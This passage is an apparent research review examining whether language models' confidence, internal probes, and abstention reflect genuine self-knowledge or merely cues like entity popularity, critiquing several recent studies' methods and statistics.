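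GPT-5.4 is also more selective about which subjects it describes. Given 100 entities that don't exist, it made statements about 22, compared with 43 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 91 for Llama 4 Scout. If it also makes no statements about real entities it has learned little about, the obscure subjects it does describe are mostly ones it has learned well. Requiring an answer about every subject would remove this selection, and popularity might then predict correctness again.

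The benchmark didn't record confidence, so it can't show whether these models' confidence still predicts correctness after controlling for popularity. A regression that fits one popularity coefficient to all three models would average a falling, a rising and a nearly flat trend, leaving some effect of popularity in the results for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2.

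## Wrong answers about familiar subjects

Wrong answers about subjects a model knows well are the hardest case for a familiarity heuristic. If confidence reflects only how familiar the subject is, it should be as high for these errors as for correct answers, and the AUROC between the two groups should be close to 0.5. Cheang, Chan and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025), revised in 2026 as *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. They selected errors by looking inside the model for evidence that the subject's name had shaped the answer, rather than by page views.

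### Sorting errors by their link to the subject

A model asked where Barack Obama was born might answer Chicago, because the city often appears near his name in its training text. It might also say that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, without having learned anything about her. Cheang and colleagues call the Chicago answer an "associated hallucination" and the Portland answer an "unassociated hallucination".

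They tested two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on 12,293 questions about people. Each question asked for a father, mother, spouse or date of birth, in the form of a sentence to complete, such as "The name of the father of Joe Biden is". They sorted the answers in four steps:

1. The model completes the sentence, and software marks the answer right or wrong.
2. The researchers run the same sentence again but block attention from the subject's name, so the model can't use the name when it produces the answer.
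3. They measure how far the model's output probabilities have shifted between the two runs.
4. They average this shift over all the correct answers. A wrong answer with a larger shift than the average counts as associated, and any other wrong answer as unassociated.

Their measure of the shift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original probabilities *P* and the blocked ones *Q*:

$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,KL(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,KL(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

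*KL* is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. In bits, the result is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing and 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap.

LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. Mistral's numbers were similar. The researchers also divided the subjects into three groups by page views. These are LLaMA's results for the lowest and highest groups:

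| Page views | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Correct answers outnumber associated errors by roughly four or five to one in both groups, so page views barely help distinguish the two. But most errors about the most-viewed people are unassociated, so an error about a famous person is not necessarily an associated error.

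### What confidence still detects

The researchers compared correct answers with each kind of error separately. They trained probes on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, tested them on 200 of each, and repeated this with five random splits. One probe used the activations at the subject's name. Another used the attention from the end of the sentence to the name, similar to the attention probe of Yuksekgonul and colleagues. A third used the activations at the last token, from which the model produces its answer. They also sampled five answers to each question and measured how well the answers agreed. The table gives AUROCs.

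| Score | Associated, LLaMA | Associated, Mistral | Unassociated, LLaMA | Unassociated, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page views | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Attention probe | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Subject probe | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Last-token probe | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

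Pooling the errors would hide most of this. Associated errors make up 16% of LLaMA's errors, so the pooled AUROC of answer probability would be about 0.16 × 0.49 + 0.84 × 0.86 = 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.81 for page views, which contain no information about the model, so a pooled AUROC of 0.80 does not by itself show self-knowledge.

On associated errors, the last-token probe's AUROC is higher than that of page views by 0.21 for LLaMA and 0.11 for Mistral, which is some evidence of a small remaining signal. With 200 answers of each kind, the standard error on a single test set is about 0.03, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain either probe score. The Mistral comparison is less certain because an appendix to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* gives page views an AUROC of 0.57 instead of 0.52. Even with the 0.57 figure, the bell-curve model used earlier for confidence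 and popularity gives the probe an AUROC of at least 0.61 among equally viewed subjects.

A signal of this size has limited practical use. At one cut-off, LLaMA's last-token probe flagged 60% of associated errors but also 32% of correct answers. For unassociated errors, the figures were 87% and 7.5%.

Some of the probe's score may also reflect the kind of fact being asked about, because the study does not describe balancing parents, spouses and dates between right and wrong answers. The kind of fact could affect answer probability and agreement too, because dates and names have different numbers of plausible alternatives.

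The 2025 version of the paper concludes that internal states contain no information about truth, only patterns of recall. The 2026 version says that they "mainly" reflect recall, which fits an AUROC of 0.69 better.

### Correct answers did not face the same filter

Every associated error has a larger shift than the average correct answer, but the researchers kept all the correct answers, including those with small shifts. According to the 2025 version, they assumed that correct answers inherently depend on the subject. Some may not, since a model can be right by guessing a common first name. The comparison is therefore between errors that depend heavily on the subject and correct answers whose dependence on it varies widely.

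This imbalance can hide a real signal. Suppose that a score measures only how much an answer depends on the subject, and that half the correct answers have shifts above the threshold, distributed like those of the associated errors. These correct answers score higher than an associated error half the time, and the correct answers below the threshold always score lower, so the AUROC is 0.25, not 0.5. Answer probability likely rises with dependence on the subject, given how well it separates correct answers from unassociated errors. Its AUROC of 0.49 might therefore combine this downward bias with some information about correctness.

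A trained probe could benefit from the same imbalance by learning that answers with smaller shifts are more likely to be correct. In this example, it would score 0.75 without detecting anything about truth. So the last-token probe's scores of 0.69 and 0.63 may overstate the remaining signal, even though answer probability may understate it.

Agreement among samples is more informative here. The researchers didn't fit it to their labels, so fitting couldn't have made it exploit the imbalance, and it still scored 0.62 for both models. They could remove the imbalance by discarding correct answers below the threshold, or by matching each associated error with a correct answer that has a similar shift and similar page views.

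The shift also depends on how confident the model was initially. Two wrong answers may both depend entirely on the subject, so that blocking the name reduces their probability to almost nothing. If one starts at 0.9 and the other at 0.3, and the alternatives to each keep their relative proportions, the shift is 0.76 bits for the first and 0.17 bits for the second. With a threshold between these values, only the more confident error would count as associated.

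The procedure therefore partly sorts errors by confidence. Some of the gap in answer probability (0.49 versus 0.86) follows from how the researchers defined the groups, regardless of what the model knows about itself. They acknowledge that their labels guarantee a strong effect of attention, and they offer interventions on other parts of the model as independent evidence. But they measure those effects with the same divergence, which also depends on confidence.

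A large shift can occur even if the model has learned nothing about the person. The name Hiroshi Tanaka suggests a Japanese father, and blocking it would remove that clue. Cheang and colleagues left out questions about citizenship because models can often guess it from the wording, but three of their four kinds of question ask for a relative's name, which the wording can also hint at.

The study also didn't match answers on page views. LLaMA's AUROC of 0.48 for page views means that neither group tends to have more popular subjects, although their popularity could still be spread differently. Calculating AUROC within the tier of most-viewed people would control for popularity more directly. It would also include all errors about them, about 71% of which are unassociated. If the overall AUROCs also held within this tier, answer probability would have an AUROC of about 0.75. The near-chance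 result for associated errors therefore doesn't show that confidence fails on famous subjects in general.

### When the verdict depends on the question

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, also blocked attention, but they recorded how this changed a probe's prediction of whether an answer was right. They used 12 models and four question sets, including PopQA. They classified an answer as question-anchored if blocking the question's key words flipped the prediction, and as answer-anchored if it did not.

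Question-anchored answers tended to be about more popular entities and were more often correct. For answer-anchored answers, the probe's output hardly changed when the researchers removed the question. The probe's output for obscure entities therefore often depended on the answer's wording.

For familiar subjects, the probe tends to rely on information that flows from the question to the answer. This flow is strong for both associated errors and correct answers, which helps explain why probes confuse them. But the probe was probably responding at least partly to whether the subject matched the answer, and not to familiarity alone. Luo and colleagues also kept correct answers but replaced the subject in each question with one from another question chosen at random. This changed the probe's prediction much more often for question-anchored answers than for answer-anchored ones, even though the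 new subject could be as famous as the old one.

A mismatch between an answer and a random subject is much easier to detect than an associated error, because a random subject usually has no connection with the answer, whereas Chicago has a strong connection with Obama. The comparison between the two kinds of answer also favors question-anchored answers by design, because they are defined as the ones whose verdicts change when the question does.

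A model's ability to catch an associated error may depend on whether it has also stored the right answer, since it can't compare its answer with a fact it never learned. *HACK* (2025) isolates errors that a model makes with high certainty despite having the correct knowledge. Associated errors could include both these and errors about facts the model never learned, and Cheang and colleagues didn't separate the two.

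The misleading association may also come from another part of the question. In an example from *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), a model was asked which society elected Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020 and wrongly answered the Association for Computing Machinery, probably because the question called her a "computer scientist". Blocking attention from Adve's name might hardly change that answer, so the sorting procedure could classify it as unassociated even though a strong association produced it.

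### Training a model to refuse

Cheang and colleagues also tested whether LLaMA could learn to abstain on each kind of error. They replaced 1,000 wrong answers with refusals, left 1,000 correct answers unchanged, and fine-tuned the model on both sets. They then tested it on 200 questions of each type.

After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new unassociated errors, 28% of associated errors and 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. The last two rates are practically equal, so the model had learned nothing that distinguished associated errors from correct answers. For a yes-or-no response like refusal, the AUROC is

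$$\frac{1 + \text{refusal rate on errors} - \text{refusal rate on correct answers}}{2}$$

This gives 0.76 for unassociated errors and 0.49 for associated ones.

Such training can still make a model more accurate when it answers. If these refusal rates applied to all 12,293 questions and the remaining answers stayed the same, accuracy on attempted questions would rise from 29% to 51%. But associated errors, the kind that confidence is worst at detecting, would rise from 16% to 43% of all errors, because the refusals would mostly remove errors that familiarity can identify.

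Training on associated errors worked poorly even for errors of the same kind. The model refused 33% of new associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones. The researchers argue that associated errors have too little in common for the model to learn a general rule. They measured how similar the last-token activations were within each group, on a scale where 1 means they all point in the same direction. In a late layer of LLaMA, the average was about 0.5 for unassociated errors but 0.2 for both associated errors and correct answers. When a model has little information about the subject, its activations mostly reflect the wording of the question, so it can learn to refuse based on a pattern these questions share.

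The explanation is plausible, but overlap between the groups doesn't rule out a small consistent difference, and the probe's 0.69 may reflect one. The training also made only one pass through 2,000 examples and updated only a small set of added weights, so another method might achieve a refusal rate above 33%.

### Popular wrong options in multiple-choice questions

A familiar answer can also mislead a model, even if the subject is not familiar. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* tests this with 12,210 multiple-choice questions from four existing datasets. GPT-4o proposed 20 wrong answers for each question. The researchers kept the question and right answer the same but varied which three wrong answers appeared with them. These were either random, all more popular than the right answer, or all less popular, as measured by Wikipedia page views. The researchers tested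 22 open models and measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option.

Mean confidence hardly changed with the popularity of the chosen option, while accuracy fell sharply for popular choices. Taken at face value, this suggests that models are just as confident in popular answers, even though those answers are nearly always wrong. A similar breakdown in the appendix shows why accuracy falls. It uses a version of MuSiQue, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, in which every wrong option is more popular than the right one.

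| Popularity of the chosen option | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or less | 0.526 | 0.464 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.572 | 0.565 |
| Above 0.7 | 0.524 | 0.035 |

The researchers scaled popularity so that the most popular option in each question scores 1, and in this version that option is always wrong.

A model that ignored popularity would show almost the same fall in accuracy. The models answered 37% of these questions correctly, and about 4% of correct answers in MuSiQue have a popularity above 0.7. If a model with this accuracy picked at random among the wrong options whenever it made an error, its accuracy in the top group would be between 2% and 7%, depending on how many of the other wrong options also score above 0.7. The observed 3.5% is within that range, so the choice of wrong options can account for the whole fall without any bias toward famous names.

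Another result in the paper has the same problem. Five models answered MuSiQue questions first without options and then as multiple choice. When they missed a multiple-choice question that they had earlier answered correctly, they picked an option more popular than the right answer 99.8% of the time. The researchers had made every wrong option more popular than the right answer, so this figure was bound to be close to 100%.

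Changes in accuracy are better evidence because the question and right answer stay fixed. Averaged over the 22 models and four datasets, accuracy was 42.5% with random wrong options, 43.8% with popular ones and 43.3% with obscure ones, so popular wrong options didn't make the test harder overall. The researchers suggest that some very famous names are easy to rule out. They also point out that 29% of the errors made with popular wrong options were on questions the same model got right with obscure ones. But since accuracy was nearly equal with both, models must have gotten about as many questions right with popular options and wrong with obscure ones.

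Two stronger models, both from 2025, did score lower when the wrong options were popular. On 874 MuSiQue questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 65.1% with random wrong options, 58.7% with popular ones and 67.3% with obscure ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.8%, 55.4% and 64.6% respectively. Perhaps these models could already rule out most random options, so a famous and plausible alternative made more difference, but the study doesn't test this.

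The "None of the Above" questions also suggest that popularity affects answers less than the headline comparison implies. The most popular name received 34% of choices, and the correct option, "None of the Above", received 11%. The other 55% went to two obscure names, about 27.5% each on average. The most popular name therefore had only a modest lead over each obscure one, and much of the failure came from a tendency to avoid "None of the Above". That tendency varied greatly between models. On MuSiQue, Qwen2.5-7B chose "None of the Above" 3.2% of the time and DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose it 68.6% of the time.

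The flat average confidence is also misleading, because it combines models that behave differently. When the wrong options were popular, the rank correlation between a model's confidence and the popularity of its choice was negative for 20 of the 22 models on MuSiQue, and as low as −0.27 for Phi-4. On EntityQuestions, a set of simpler factual questions, it was negative for 21 models and as low as −0.39 for Qwen2.5-32B. Popular choices were nearly always wrong in this version, so most models were at least slightly less confident when they made these errors. Averaging over models can hide this if overconfident models make more of the popular choices. Gemma-2-9B, for example, had a mean confidence of 0.83 on MuSiQue but was right only 34% of the time.

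## Comparing a model with outside predictors on the same questions

A predictor with no access to a model can try to forecast which questions the model will get wrong. If its forecasts are as accurate as the model's own confidence, that confidence may depend only on features of the question, such as how famous its subject is. The comparison doesn't require a measure of popularity, because the predictor can learn from any feature of the question that correlates with right or wrong answers.

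### People against item difficulty

Psychologists have made this comparison with people. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986), in *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, asked 168 students general-knowledge questions, such as the capital of Chile, until each student had failed to recall at least 12 answers. The students ranked the failed questions by feeling of knowing, which here meant how likely they thought they were to recognise the answer. In a later test on the same questions, students picked the answer from a list, relearned it, or tried to identify it when it flashed on a screen, depending on their group.

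The researchers compared each student's ranking with two rankings based on other people's responses. One used normative item difficulty, the share of other people who had recalled the answer. The other used the average feeling of knowing among people who had not recalled it. The researchers measured accuracy with gamma (*G*), a rank correlation. The value 0.5*G* + 0.5 is the probability that the higher-ranked of two questions had the better test result, which is much like an AUROC but leaves out ties.

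| Ranking | Gamma | Probability of the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Normative item difficulty | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Student's own feeling of knowing | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Other people's feeling of knowing | 0.12 | 0.56 |

Other people's success predicted a student's results better than the student's own feeling did. But the students weren't simply estimating difficulty, since the gamma between their rankings and difficulty was only 0.19. When Nelson and colleagues compared pairs of questions of similar difficulty in the multiple-choice groups, the student's feeling predicted results with a gamma of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for difficulty, so the feeling contained information that the difficulty ranking lacked. Difficulty also contained information that the feeling lacked, since it still had a gamma of 0.28 with results among questions that a student had ranked equally.

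An outside predictor can therefore be more accurate overall even when people have some self-knowledge. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found something similar in a model with 2.6 billion parameters. A probe read the model's activations during its first 48 tokens of reasoning about a logic puzzle and predicted whether the model would solve it. On 1,164 questions, simple features of the question, combined with the probability of the words the model had written, predicted success about as well as the probe did. Yet when the model gave one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. Question difficulty can't explain that, but another language model that read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe.

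An outsider's accuracy also depends on what the outsider can see. In *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing* (Jameson, Nelson and colleagues, 1993), 106 people predicted which unanswered questions they would get right on a multiple-choice test. They did better than observers who had watched them try to answer, and the observers did better than judges who knew almost nothing about them. The observers could use cues such as how long a person took to give up.

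Even the person's own advantage may not come from direct access to the stored answer. *How do we know that we know?* (Koriat, 1993) argued that people judge whether they know an answer by how much comes to mind while they search, whether or not it is correct. *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* (Koriat, 1995) found that the feeling of knowing was stronger for questions that tend to bring some answer to mind, regardless of whether people later recognised the right one. How well the feeling predicted recognition depended heavily on how often those answers were correct.

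### A small text encoder as the outsider

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) uses sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, as the outside predictor. sBERT turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Seo, Lee and Yeo trained a small neural network on these numbers to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer a question correctly. They trained a second network, the model's own probe, on Llama's activations just before it answered.

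On ParaRel, a set of about 25,000 factual prompts in 31 domains, the encoder had an AUROC of 0.826 and Llama's own probe had 0.888. The encoder did so well because Llama's accuracy was very high in some domains and very low in others. The answer key caused part of this variation. For example, it accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A predictor needs no information about Bernoulli or Llama to learn that answers about fields of work tend to be marked wrong.

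When the researchers trained on some domains and tested on others, the encoder's AUROC fell to 0.576 and the probe's to 0.703. Most of what the encoder had learned was evidently specific to the domains. The probe's score also fell a lot, which suggests that it had relied on some of the same shortcuts. A score that didn't need training on each domain did better than the probe. When the researchers prompted Llama to answer in one word, the probabilities of its leading candidates for the first token gave an AUROC of 0.731 with the domains separated this way.

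Seo and colleagues call the encoder's AUROC the approximate question-side effect. They subtract it from the probe's AUROC and attribute the difference to self-awareness. On ParaRel, the difference grows from 0.06 to 0.13 when the domains are separate. They conclude that the probe relies more on information about the model when the shortcuts are weaker.

However, subtracting AUROCs in this way doesn't work, because the scale ends at 1 and the same extra information raises a high score by less than a low one. The bell-curve model used earlier for confidence and popularity gives a better comparison. With the encoder's score in place of popularity, it gives the lowest AUROC the probe could have among questions the encoder scores equally.

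The table applies this to the results for Llama-3-8B. Mintaka is a set of trivia questions, and Explain is a set of requests to explain a named subject, such as Simone Biles. The version of Mintaka with separate domains also leaves out yes-or-no and numerical questions.

| Dataset | Encoder | Own probe | Difference | Probe at equal encoder scores (lowest estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same domains | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
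| ParaRel, separate domains | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Mintaka, same domains | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| Mintaka, separate domains | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Explain, same domains | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Explain, separate domains | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.07 | 0.65 |

On ParaRel, the difference doubles while the lowest estimate falls from 0.78 to 0.69, so the larger difference is not good evidence that the probe uses more information about the language model. The estimates also suggest that the probe contains a fair amount of information that the encoder lacks, if the bell-curve model is roughly right.

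But that information could be popularity. Seo and colleagues chose a small encoder, sBERT, because it holds little factual knowledge, which should limit it to simple properties such as a question's domain and form. Recognising that Barack Obama is famous and George Rankin is not also takes factual knowledge, and sBERT may have too little to do it. In the earlier two-tier example, a probe that detects only fame has an AUROC of 0.80. An encoder that can't recognise famous names would have an AUROC of 0.50, and subtracting its score from the probe's would wrongly attribute the whole 0.30 difference to self-awareness.

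The encoder's score therefore probably understates how much a predictor could learn from the question. Giving the encoder the subject's page views as well would be an easy improvement. Without a stronger baseline like this, the gap between 0.576 and 0.703 shows only that Llama's activations are more informative than what a weak encoder extracts from the question.

### Other language models as outsiders

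A full-sized language model is a stronger outsider because it has read about the same famous people. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained language models to predict their own success and each other's. Most of these comparisons used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with about 10,000 examples for training and 3,500 for testing. In one version the predictor saw the question but not the answer. These are the AUROCs for the two largest models that they compared directly:

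| Model whose success is predicted | Qwen2.5-72B as predictor | Llama3-70B as predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.747 |

Qwen predicted its own success better than Llama predicted Qwen's, but Qwen also predicted Llama's success slightly better than Llama itself did. Xiao and colleagues found no consistent advantage for self-prediction across several model families.

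Self-prediction could still have a small advantage. Averaging over both models cancels the effect of Qwen being the better predictor overall, and gives an AUROC of 0.755 for self-prediction and 0.743 for predicting the other model. The same calculation for two pairs of smaller models gives self-prediction an advantage of 0.009 and 0.005. These differences are no larger than the sampling error of a single AUROC, which is about 0.01 here. In another test, which used five models and no training, the average was 0.685 for self-prediction and 0.694 for predicting other models. If models have any special access to their own correctness on these questions, it improves their predictions very little.

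The outsider sometimes won by a wide margin when it also saw the answer. For example, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness with an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.788 for Llama itself. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge. If Qwen knows the right answer, it can detect that Llama's is different, whereas Llama is likely to repeat its own mistake. An outsider that sees the answer is therefore partly checking it against what it knows, so its success is little evidence of whether the target model has self-knowledge.

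MMLU is also a poor test of the familiarity heuristic because most of its questions are about academic subjects, not people or works of varying fame. Finding no self-advantage on MMLU therefore doesn't rule one out on entity questions.

Results are mixed when models predict their own behaviour instead of their correctness. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned from the same training data to predict the behaviour of one of them, and the other model did as well as the model itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 predicted other models' behaviour from records of their past behaviour, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.28 with the results, compared with 0.19 for the models' own predictions from the same records. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped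 predict that behaviour more than another model's explanations did, even when the other model was stronger. A model could have special access to some facts about itself and not others, so access to its own factual knowledge needs a separate test.

### Testing only where models disagree

Two models trained on similar text tend to know the same facts, so an outside model's activations may predict the target's success because they contain information about the outside model's own success. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argued that this can hide a real advantage of predicting from the target's own activations. They looked for that advantage on the questions where exactly one of the two models was right.

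They used three models of similar size: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Three datasets tested factual recall (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two tested mathematics (MATH and GSM1K). For each target model, they trained linear probes to predict its correctness from activations at the last token of the question. Some probes used the target's own activations, and others used the activations of another model reading the same question. They averaged the AUROC over layers.

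When all questions were analyzed together, the outside probes generally matched the target model's own probe. The exception was Gemma, whose own probe did better on factual questions. But Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' success, so its lead may only mean that it represents questions better.

The models agreed on about 80% of factual questions, in the sense that both were right or both were wrong. Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all questions and then tested them only on the other 20%. The target's own probe now beat the outside probes for every combination of the three models and three factual datasets, and every difference was statistically significant. They describe the advantage as about 5%, but this is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC that the target's own probe closes:

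$$\frac{\text{own} - \text{outside}}{1 - \text{outside}}$$

The differences in AUROC itself are smaller. The table gives the range across the three factual datasets from a later version of the test, which adds the larger Qwen-3-32B as both a target and an outsider.

| Target | Own minus best outside, all questions | Own minus best outside, disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.017 to 0.021 | 0.023 to 0.034 |
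| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.012 to 0.002 | 0.018 to 0.032 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | 0.015 to 0.016 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.014 to −0.006 | 0.000 to 0.022 |

The published figures also imply that the three original models' own probes had average AUROCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on disagreements. These averages include early layers, where the advantage is close to zero. At the best layer, the models' own probes reached about 0.53 to 0.59 and led the outside probes by 0.03 to 0.08. This is some evidence of a self-advantage, but even the models' own probes are barely better than chance on these questions. Low scores are expected because disagreements exclude most questions that are easy or hard for every model.

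In mathematics there was no self-advantage, even on disagreements. On MATH, the target's own probe was behind the best outside probe by 0.004 to 0.011 for all four models. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that any model can judge the difficulty of a mathematics problem from the problem itself, while factual recall depends on what each model has stored. The self-advantage on factual questions also appears only from about the tenth to fifteenth layer and then grows, which fits retrieval from memory.

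### Does the selection handicap the outsider?

When the test includes only questions on which the two models disagree, the outside model is right exactly when the target is wrong. Any information about the outside model's own success, which helped its probe predict the target's success on the full test, therefore misleads the probe on these questions.

An extreme example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that half the questions are easy and half are hard, and that two models, the target and the outsider, each get 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right, independently. They agree on 82% of the questions, close to the rate that Ashuach and colleagues found. The target's activations contain only an estimate of difficulty that is correct 80% of the time. The outsider's activations contain the same estimate, along with perfect information about whether the outsider will be right.

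A probe trained on the outsider's activations learns to use both signals, because the outsider's success is a good further clue that a question is easy. The AUROCs for predicting the target's success are:

| Probe | All questions | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Target's own | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Outsider's | 0.86 | 0.00 |

In this case, only the outsider has self-knowledge. The target still appears to have a large self-advantage on disagreements, although its activations contain no information about itself. If the two models swap roles, the one with self-knowledge also shows an advantage, so one model's self-knowledge can produce a gap in both directions.

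This weakens the claim that all three models have privileged knowledge of their own correctness. Every pair of models showed the gap, which requires at least one model in each pair to have some model-specific signal. At least two of the three must therefore have such a signal, but the third might not.

Ashuach and colleagues recognised part of the problem. They trained on all the questions rather than on disagreements alone, because a probe trained only on disagreements could learn to reverse the outsider's signal. But this leaves the outsider's probe with a signal that points the wrong way during the test.

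In their appendix, they respond to a different objection, that disagreements may just be harder or less typical questions on which probes behave differently. They argue that the target's own probe and the outside probes should then get worse by similar amounts, but the outside probes got much worse and the target's own probe kept an advantage. This is a reasonable answer to that objection, but it doesn't rule out a reversed signal, which would also make the outside probes get worse by more than the target's own.

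Two of their results suggest that the handicap is modest. The best outside probes had AUROCs of about 0.48 to 0.56 on disagreements, well above the zero in the example. Selecting disagreements also produced no self-advantage on MATH, so the selection doesn't create one automatically. But the self-advantage on factual questions is only a few hundredths, and a slight handicap could account for much of it.

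Using a third model as the outside predictor would make the comparison fairer. To test Llama's self-knowledge, for example, researchers could select questions on which Llama and Gemma disagree and train the outside probe on Qwen's activations. Qwen might be right or wrong on any of these questions, so information about its own success would no longer necessarily mislead the probe about Llama's.

Another solution is to treat both models alike. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to predict yes or no whether they could answer each question, then compared the models in pairs. If the predictions reflect each model's own abilities, then on questions where one model predicted yes and the other no, the one that predicted yes should do better.

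This happened barely more often than in shuffled data, and the small excess disappeared when Moran and Whiting controlled for the models' overall accuracy. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about what was hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Mathematics seemed to be an exception only because reasoning models tried to solve the problem before saying whether they could.

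The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Moran and Whiting measured what models say about themselves, while Ashuach and colleagues measured what a trained probe can find in the models' activations. A weak signal could be present in the activations without affecting a yes-or-no reply. That signal would help someone who monitors the model with a probe, but not a user who asks the model whether it knows.

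### Private familiarity

Even if a third-model test confirmed the self-advantage on factual questions, the advantage might not come from knowledge of individual facts. Models differ in their training text and in which names they retain from it. One model's training text may include many articles about a Polish athlete who hardly appears in another's. The first model is then more likely to answer questions about this athlete, and its activations will show that the name is familiar. An outside model can't detect this familiarity, and a control for page views can't capture it either, because the athlete has the same page views whichever model is answering.

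Very little private familiarity would be enough to match the published results. Suppose that Llama is more familiar with the person in half of the questions on which Llama and Qwen disagree, and Qwen is more familiar in the other half. Suppose also that the more familiar model is correct on 55% of these questions. A probe that detects only Llama's familiarity would then predict Llama's success with an AUROC of 0.55, while one that detects only Qwen's familiarity would predict Llama's success with an AUROC of 0.45. This gap of 0.10 is larger than any that Ashuach and colleagues found.

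One of Ashuach and colleagues' own experiments makes this explanation more plausible. They replaced each question with a sentence that listed only its names and nouns, and trained probes on the target's activations for that sentence. The probes still recovered 54% of the original AUROC above chance on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. The researchers conclude that much of the factual signal comes from familiarity with concepts. A sentence that only mentions a film and its country of origin contains no question about a particular fact, so a probe trained on the activations for it has to rely mostly on how the model represents those names.

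Running the same experiment on disagreements would show whether the self-advantage persists when the questions are reduced to names and nouns. If it did, private familiarity would be the likely explanation. If it disappeared, the advantage would have to come from the rest of the question, possibly the particular fact it asks for.

Asking several questions about the same entity would be a stricter test, but a model could still score well by tracking only the kind of fact. In the earlier example, a confidence score that did this reached a same-entity AUROC of 0.86. Comparing the model with an outside probe would fix this weakness. The outside probe could also learn that occupations are easier than birthplaces and would do equally well, so the model would get no credit for the shortcut. Familiarity with the person's name would be the same for both questions, so it could not give either probe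 an advantage.

If the model's own probe still did better, name familiarity would no longer be a good explanation. That would leave two of the explanations given earlier for a remaining signal, detection of the stored fact and familiarity with the question's topic.

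## Abstention and delegation with difficulty cues controlled

Abstention is a yes-or-no decision, so it doesn't separate a model's ability to tell which questions it would answer correctly from its willingness to answer. The answer the model would have given is also missing, so abstentions alone don't show which were justified. Testing whether abstention reflects more than entity popularity requires solving both problems.

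### Willingness to answer

Models differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight recent models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and let them abstain. When a correct option was present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Replacing the correct option with a wrong one raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, though a careful model should abstain far more often when no option is correct.

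The wording of the prompt can affect abstention as much as the choice of model. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When instructed to abstain if their probability of being correct was below 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

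Abstention makes it hard to compare what two models know, because a model may decline to describe entities it could have described correctly. Robertson and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of entities correctly, and concluded that they had the same breadth of knowledge. But Llama abstained on about 31% of the entities and Gemma on less than 3%. If Llama could have correctly described a third of the entities it declined, it knew about 49% of the full set, and many of its abstentions were unnecessary.

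Models can often abstain on problems they are able to solve. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), GPT-5.4-nano solved 61.9% of a set of logic problems when it had to answer, but abstained on 69.4% of them when given an "Unknown" option. These percentages sum to more than 131%, so it abstained on at least half of the problems it had solved.

### Forcing an answer

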